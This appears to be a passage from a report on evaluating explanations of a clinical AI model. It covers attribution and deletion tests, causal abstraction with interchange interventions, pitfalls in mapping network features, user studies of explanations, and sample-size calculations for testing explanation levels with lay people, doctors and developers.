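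A doctor who reads "22 points from the opacity" could easily conclude that the estimate would be 52% without it. "Imaging raised the estimate by 44 points" is much less misleading, since deleting the imaging findings lowers the estimate by 48. The 4-point difference arises because deletion removes all 8 points that the model adds for combining a symptom with an imaging finding, while the attributions split those points between the two groups. The finer explanation can therefore mislead when the coarser one does not. LIME has the same problem with this model, since a linear equation fitted to all 16 combinations of findings, weighted equally, gives the opacity 23 points.

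Redundant findings also make the published deletion tests harder to interpret. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support its reasoning steps with quotations from the question, then redacted one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. When Bolla and colleagues deleted the clinical concepts that their models had cited, 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

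The other reasons may still have been true despite these figures. Suppose the four-input model answers "pneumonia" whenever its estimate is at least 50%. Deleting any single finding leaves the estimate at 64% or higher, so the answer never changes. An explanation that correctly named all four findings would score zero. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound.

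Redundancy might also explain a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Cited concepts changed the answer more often when the model was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). If several findings point to the right answer, deleting one will rarely change it, while a model that was unsure of a wrong answer may switch after any small change. Bolla and colleagues suggest instead that models reach some correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

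Similar care is needed with Afolabi and colleagues' report that redactions improved predictions more often than they harmed them. They calculated the improvement rate on questions the model had answered wrongly and the harm rate on questions it had answered correctly. ChatGPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers to improve, and its overall accuracy fell slightly after the redactions.

A hospital should therefore delete related findings together as well as one by one. Testing every pair among 30 findings would take 435 runs, so it makes sense to start with the groups in the overview. The hospital should also check that the method of deletion doesn't itself change the model's output. A black square on an X-ray is unlike anything in ordinary patient records, so the output may change because of the square rather than the missing opacity.

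### When a simple and a detailed account are both true

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to show how an explanation can be too fine. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is more specific than "because it was red", but wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

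Causal abstraction is a formal condition under which a simple account and a detailed one are both true of the same system. It requires every change in the simple account to have the same effect as the matching change in the detailed one. Geiger and colleagues show that any such simplification consists of three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging values of a variable.

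In the pneumonia example, we can merge the opacity and the phrase into one variable, "imaging finding present", which is "yes" if at least one is there and "no" if neither is. Merging them doesn't change the estimate, because the opacity alone, the phrase alone and both together all have the same effect on it.

The same simplification fails for the symptoms. Without any imaging findings, the model estimates 16% for a cough, 20% for a fever and 26% for both. A variable that only records whether the patient has a symptom can't predict which of these estimates the model will output. An overview can still report the symptoms as a group, but it shouldn't suggest that every symptom has the same effect.

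### Swapping internal states between patients

The tests so far cover only inputs and outputs. For the developer, a claim about the model's internals also needs an interchange intervention, which works like activation patching but compares the result with the prediction of a simple account of the model. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical work that intervened on a model's internal states to test its reasoning in this way.

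Suppose a developer believes that a certain group of neurons stores whether there is an imaging finding. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a base patient, for example one with fever and cough but no imaging findings. The model's estimate is 26%.
2. Choose a source patient, for example one whose only finding is the phrase "new infiltrate".
3. Run the model on the base patient, but replace the state of the neuron group with its state from the source patient's run.
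4. Make the same replacement in the simple account. The base patient now has fever, cough and "imaging finding present", so the account predicts 74%.

If the network also outputs 74%, this pair of patients counts as a match. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all pairs that match:

accuracy = (1 / n²) · Σ_b Σ_s [H(b, s) = N(b, s)].

Here n is the number of possible inputs, b is the base and s is the source. H(b, s) and N(b, s) are the outputs of the simple account and the network after the replacement. The square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

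The neuron group could instead respond only to the opacity, while the phrase reaches the output by a separate route and a later layer combines the two. A network like this gives the right estimate for all 16 inputs, so the interchange test can reveal that the developer is wrong about the neurons, although no deletion test on the inputs could. The table shows the results for base patients with fever and cough.

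| Imaging findings of the source patient | Simple account predicts | Network, base patient without the phrase | Network, base patient with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | **74%** |
| Opacity | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Phrase | 74% | **26%** | 74% |
| Both | 74% | 74% | 74% |

The two results in bold don't match the prediction. Other symptoms change the percentages but not the pattern, so 192 of the 256 possible pairs match, an accuracy of 75%. If the neurons had responded to either finding, the accuracy would have been 100%.

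The patient's explanation is equally true of both networks, since it doesn't mention neurons. The difference matters to the developer because suppressing this neuron group would stop the model from using the opacity, but the phrase could still produce the same diagnosis.

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives a similar example, a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. The network is right for every input, but its interchange accuracy is 81.25% because 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output. The researchers trained it on one such swap, which raised its interchange accuracy to 100% without changing its ordinary behaviour.

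### How freely the mapping may be chosen

Networks trained on complex tasks rarely reach 100%, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats the accuracy as a measure of how closely the simple account fits the network. But an average can hide important failures. An account that matches 98% of pairs could be wrong about every patient who was lying down.

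A more basic problem is deciding which part of the network corresponds to "imaging finding present". The information may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually train a mapping that transforms the activations before the swap. The more complicated this mapping is allowed to be, the easier it is to get a match.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Such mappings also reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. Those models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the mapping.

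Many researchers try to avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this restriction isn't enough. In their thought experiment, an ordinary English model has one direction for whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and another for whether the verb should be singular or plural. A linear mapping can join the two directions into one. Swapping "woman" for "man" then changes "is" to "are", as if the subject's gender determined whether the model used a singular or plural verb.

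Such false features appeared in experiments on grammatical agreement and on the addition of two-digit numbers. A match under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful. A developer looking for a "lying down" variable could likewise find one in a pneumonia model that doesn't use the patient's position to make a diagnosis.

The developer can reduce this risk by choosing the type of mapping before seeing the results and testing it on patients whose records were not used to train the mapping. Here too, comparing the model with an untrained copy can show how much of the accuracy comes from the mapping alone.

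## Testing an explanation on the people it is meant for

Deletion tests and interchange interventions can show that an explanation is true to the pneumonia model, but not that the doctor understands it or decides better with it. Finding that out requires giving the explanation to doctors and measuring what they do. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They note that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers have not agreed on a common framework.

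### What each measure can show

| Measure | What the doctor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | guesses the model's estimate for a new patient | whether he notices a wrong estimate |
| Appropriate reliance | makes diagnoses with the model's advice, some of it wrong | why he accepted or rejected the advice |
| Time and mental effort | works against a clock, then rates how hard it was | whether the effort did any good |
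| Satisfaction | rates the explanation | whether he understood it |

The most direct way to test whether people have learned how a model works is to ask them to predict its output. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this in *Beyond Satisfaction*, using a calculator that works out the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Their 189 participants chose ages for ten imaginary people or couples, seeing the calculator's answer after each one, and then tried ten more cases without help.

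A third of the participants got no explanations. Another third got useful ones, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The rest got "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add nothing, such as that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. In the test, the average error was 2.5 years with useful explanations, 3.1 with placebic ones and 2.9 with none. Of these differences, only the one between useful and placebic explanations was significant, but participants who got useful explanations earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups.

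A doctor could learn to predict exactly when a model will report pneumonia and still not notice that it is wrong about a patient. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) therefore warns against relying on tasks that substitute for the real decision when evaluating explanations.

To measure appropriate reliance, a study needs to include cases in which the model is wrong and to record separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. If the model is right for 90% of patients, a doctor who always accepts its advice will also be right for 90% of them, but will catch none of its errors.

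The rate of rejecting wrong advice can also mislead on its own. Suppose that doctors who see only the overview accept 90% of right diagnoses and 50% of wrong ones, while those who also see the evidence accept 75% and 35%. The evidence makes these doctors more suspicious, so they reject more wrong diagnoses, but it also makes them slightly worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. We can measure this with the formula for radiologists' sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right diagnoses accepted and F is the share of wrong ones accepted. Sensitivity is 1.28 with the overview alone and 1.06 with the evidence.

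*Trust Me on This* (2026) measured trust with a question that had a correct answer, asking people which of two AI responses was more trustworthy. They chose the reliable response in 84 of 300 cases without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. Explanations clearly helped, but even with them people failed to choose the reliable response in 45% of cases.

Time and effort are harder to interpret. A doctor who spends an extra minute on an explanation may be confused or may be checking the X-ray. Researchers often measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about workload, but a low score may only mean that people skimmed the text. These measures are most useful for comparing two explanations that lead to equally good decisions.

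### Why ratings cannot replace the other measures

The Social Security participants were about as satisfied with the AI agent when its explanations were empty as when they were useful, with average ratings differing by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. A satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference that the test revealed.

Other ratings depended partly on how well people did. Participants with smaller errors rated the practice as better preparation (a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error) and the explanations as more helpful (−0.32). A hospital that surveys doctors after a run of easy cases may therefore get high ratings because the cases were easy. Shymanski and colleagues studied people who knew little about pensions, and they cite evidence that experts' ratings are more informative.

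Trust ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their correlation with following the AI's advice was 0.425. Squared, that means they account for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Their correlation with using the AI's explanations was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. People who checked the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less, and one said they had checked because they didn't trust it. A hospital would probably want more of this checking, even though it goes with lower trust ratings.

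*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compared three ways of showing people how an AI agent had changed after their feedback. Average satisfaction ranged from 4.61 to 4.98, with no significant differences. But the people shown examples that highlighted a clear contrast in the agent's behaviour were the most willing to let it act for them. Theirs was also the only group in which the agents people relied on performed significantly better than the ones they didn't.

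Preferences can even reverse from one case to the next. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) asked people to choose between full explanations and contrastive ones, which explain only why the system did one thing rather than another. Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant overall preference in the remaining two. A hospital that tested explanations on only one patient's case could therefore find either type preferred, depending on the case it chose.

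Ratings still matter because a doctor who finds an explanation tedious may stop opening it, even if it would have helped him.

### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

People can understand every statement in an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026, *Explanation Navigator*) first saw this in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. One participant saw that three features had lowered an applicant's credit score and concluded that increasing those features would raise the score. But a feature attribution doesn't show what would happen if the feature's value changed.

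Giving people more information didn't reliably correct these mistakes. When participants saw three kinds of explanation side by side, some thought the new ones confirmed what they already believed. A chatbot that answered their questions with a more suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never told them why the original explanation couldn't be used to answer those questions.

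The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells users when their question goes beyond the explanation on the screen, gives the reason, and then shows another explanation that contains the answer.

They tested it online with 316 people, using a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. About half saw SHAP attributions, and the others saw curves that show how one applicant's score changes as a single feature varies. In each group, some people got only the explanation, some could also use a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and some got the full guidance. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

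Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanations contained the answers to only four questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| | Explanation only | Chatbot that points out limits | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
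| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the chatbot, people's accuracy on the questions that did have answers also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions and by 13.4 percentage points for curves. This suggests that the chatbot did not simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often, which should have lowered their accuracy on these questions. Guidance therefore corrected many of the unsupported conclusions, though people still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

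The size of the effect is less certain. People with full guidance spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those with only the explanation, and some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Participants also took the test immediately afterwards, so the study didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. For attributions, Xuan and colleagues report overall scores for two of the three groups that are four to five points higher than the separate scores imply.

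The participants' ratings did not match how well they understood the explanations. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations. For attributions, people who had learned about the limits understood the explanation better than people who had seen it alone, but rated it as less detailed.

A test of the pneumonia explanation should also include some questions that the doctor can't answer from the attributions. For example, the researcher could show the doctor the attributions and ask whether the opacity is the most important finding for every patient, or what the estimate would be if the fever went away.

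### Experiments on showing detail in steps

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. One version shows only a gauge for the whole text. The other also colours each word by its effect on the rating. Both use the same model, which adds up scores for individual words.

The researchers analysed answers from 74 participants. Before trying the two versions, the participants expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate. They then tried each version by writing about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 preferred the gauge alone, and their trust in the two versions didn't differ significantly. With a sample this size, the true share who prefer the colours could be anywhere from about 39% to 61%.

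Thirteen people said the colours were distracting, but the workload questionnaire found no difference between the versions. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge liked it because they wrongly thought it assessed the text as a whole. The colours also revealed apparent errors that the gauge hid. One participant couldn't overlook that the program had marked "isolated", the most negative thought in their text, as unimportant.

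In a second study, the researchers interviewed 12 students. Half saw the colours as they typed, while the other half saw them only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". Four of the 12 thought the colours contradicted the gauge, because they had assumed that the rating was the ratio of positive to negative words. The colours then helped one of them work out that a single strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones.

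Springer and Whittaker concluded that programs should show the rating first, then let users ask for a sentence about the method, then the most important words, and then the rest. They didn't compare this design with showing everything at once.

Eight years later, Anik and Bunt (2026) did make that comparison in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, with 32 participants. They wrote short and detailed descriptions of the data used to train AI systems, and presented each either all at once or in parts that people could open (progressive disclosure). Participants preferred the detailed descriptions and rated them higher for trust, fairness and understanding, although reading them took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce that effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

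Effort averaged only 3.5 out of 7 even for the detailed descriptions, so there may have been little to reduce. It is also unclear whether people learned more. The researchers tested understanding by asking participants to criticise the AI systems, but *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes this as a limited measure, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Some participants read only parts of the detailed text, and may have overestimated how well they understood the systems. A description of training data also differs from an explanation of one diagnosis.

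Another experiment had only 20 participants, ten new to machine learning and ten experts. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked them to use three explanation methods in a program for training models without writing code. Half of each group used the methods one at a time, and the other half used all three together.

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two arrangements (p = 0.38), but this is very weak evidence that they work equally well. With ten people in each arrangement, there are 100 ways to pair someone from one with someone from the other. One arrangement got the higher rating in 62 of these pairs (counting ties as half), and it would have needed 77 for a significant result. Novices seemed more satisfied than experts, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level either (p = 0.082). The three methods also answer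 different questions about the model, so the steps were not an overview followed by evidence.

Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, got a much clearer result by varying only the order of the sentences in an explanation. The 122 participants received recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a workshop and a concert, each with six sentences of explanation. They had earlier written about four other offers, such as a phone plan, and a program had estimated which topics each person emphasised. The table shows how well participants answered questions after the explanation had disappeared from the screen.

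| Basis for the order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own emphasis | 86.5% |
| The reader's own emphasis, with a language model choosing the order | 73.0% |
| Another participant's emphasis | 66.0% |
| The average emphasis of all other participants | 63.9% |

People understood more, but the order had no reliable effect on whether they accepted the recommendations. A gain of 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences, and it partly reflects memory, so someone should try to replicate it. If it holds, it is a problem for a scheme that gives all doctors the same order, because the order based on the average reader did no better than one based on a stranger.

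### A test of the three levels

None of these experiments compared the three levels, or gave the same explanations to lay people, doctors and developers. A test of the scheme would have to give every level to every audience. It could work like this:

1. Choose past patients whose correct diagnosis is known, including some whom the model diagnosed wrongly.
2. Write a coarse, a coarse-to-fine and a fine-grained explanation of the model's output for each patient, and check that all three are faithful.
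3. Recruit lay people, doctors and developers, and measure everyone's technical knowledge and domain knowledge.
4. Within each audience, assign people to one of the levels at random.
5. Ask everyone whether the hospital should act on the model's diagnosis or have someone check it again.

Participants from every audience should answer the same question. If doctors made diagnoses while developers looked for bugs, the results could differ because of the task rather than the audience.

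The scheme predicts that each audience will do best with its own level of explanation. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the share of wrong diagnoses that people send back for checking.

| | Coarse | Coarse-to-fine | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | **65%** | 50% | 50% |
| Doctors | 50% | **65%** | 50% |
| Developers | 50% | 50% | **65%** |

People would also have to accept correct diagnoses at least as often with the explanation level meant for them as with the other levels. Otherwise, the explanation might only have made them more suspicious.

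Other patterns would count against the scheme. If the coarse explanation worked best in all three rows, there would be no reason to write different explanations for different audiences. If doctors who program did best with the fine-grained version and other doctors did best with the coarse one, technical knowledge would matter, but the result would weaken the claim that experts need an overview followed by evidence.

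Even if the results matched the prediction, two questions would remain. One is whether the order itself helps doctors, since the levels also differ in other ways. To find out, the researchers could give another group of doctors the same coarse-to-fine sentences with the evidence first, much as Munduku rearranged the recommendations.

The other is whether the fine-grained explanation helps developers debug models, which is its purpose. It could be useful for this even if it fails on the shared question. To test this, the researchers could train a model to rely on the patient's position during the X-ray and see which explanation helps developers discover it.

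### How many people the test needs

Suppose we want to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong diagnoses that people reject. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. If each person judges one wrong diagnosis, the number of people per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

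where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. Here this gives

n = 7.84 · (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 166.

A slightly more exact formula gives 170 people per group. The nine groups in the table would then need 1,530 people, including 510 doctors. Each person could also judge one correct diagnosis, so measuring both rates wouldn't require more people.

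Clinical studies are usually far smaller. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 of them and found that they typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. A study that split 24 doctors into two groups, with each doctor making one decision, would detect the rise from 50% to 65% only about 12% of the time, so we would learn almost nothing if it found no significant difference.

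Confirming the whole pattern is harder than detecting one difference, because each audience's own level has to work better for that audience than the other two, which makes six comparisons. With 170 people per group, each comparison has an 80% chance of success, but the chance that all six succeed is only about one in three. Raising the chance of all six succeeding to 80% takes roughly 300 people per group.

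Asking each person for more decisions reduces the number of people, but by less than one might expect, because a cautious doctor tends to be cautious about every patient. If each person judges m wrong diagnoses and the correlation between one person's decisions is ρ, the required number is multiplied by

[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

With ten wrong diagnoses and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 0.28, which reduces the number of doctors needed per group from 170 to 48. The test would then need 144 doctors across the three groups instead of 510.

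It is hard to show each doctor ten wrong diagnoses without making the test unrealistic. If the model is right for 90% of patients, each doctor would have to judge about 100 cases to see ten errors. The researchers could show only 20 cases and make half of the diagnoses wrong, but doctors might soon notice that the model is unreliable and trust it less than they would at work.

A hospital that only wants to check its own pneumonia explanation can start with far fewer people. If a misunderstanding affects a share p of readers, the chance that at least one of n readers shows it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten doctors have an 89% chance of revealing a misunderstanding that affects one reader in five, if somebody asks them the right questions. The chance is only 18% for a misunderstanding that affects one reader in fifty.
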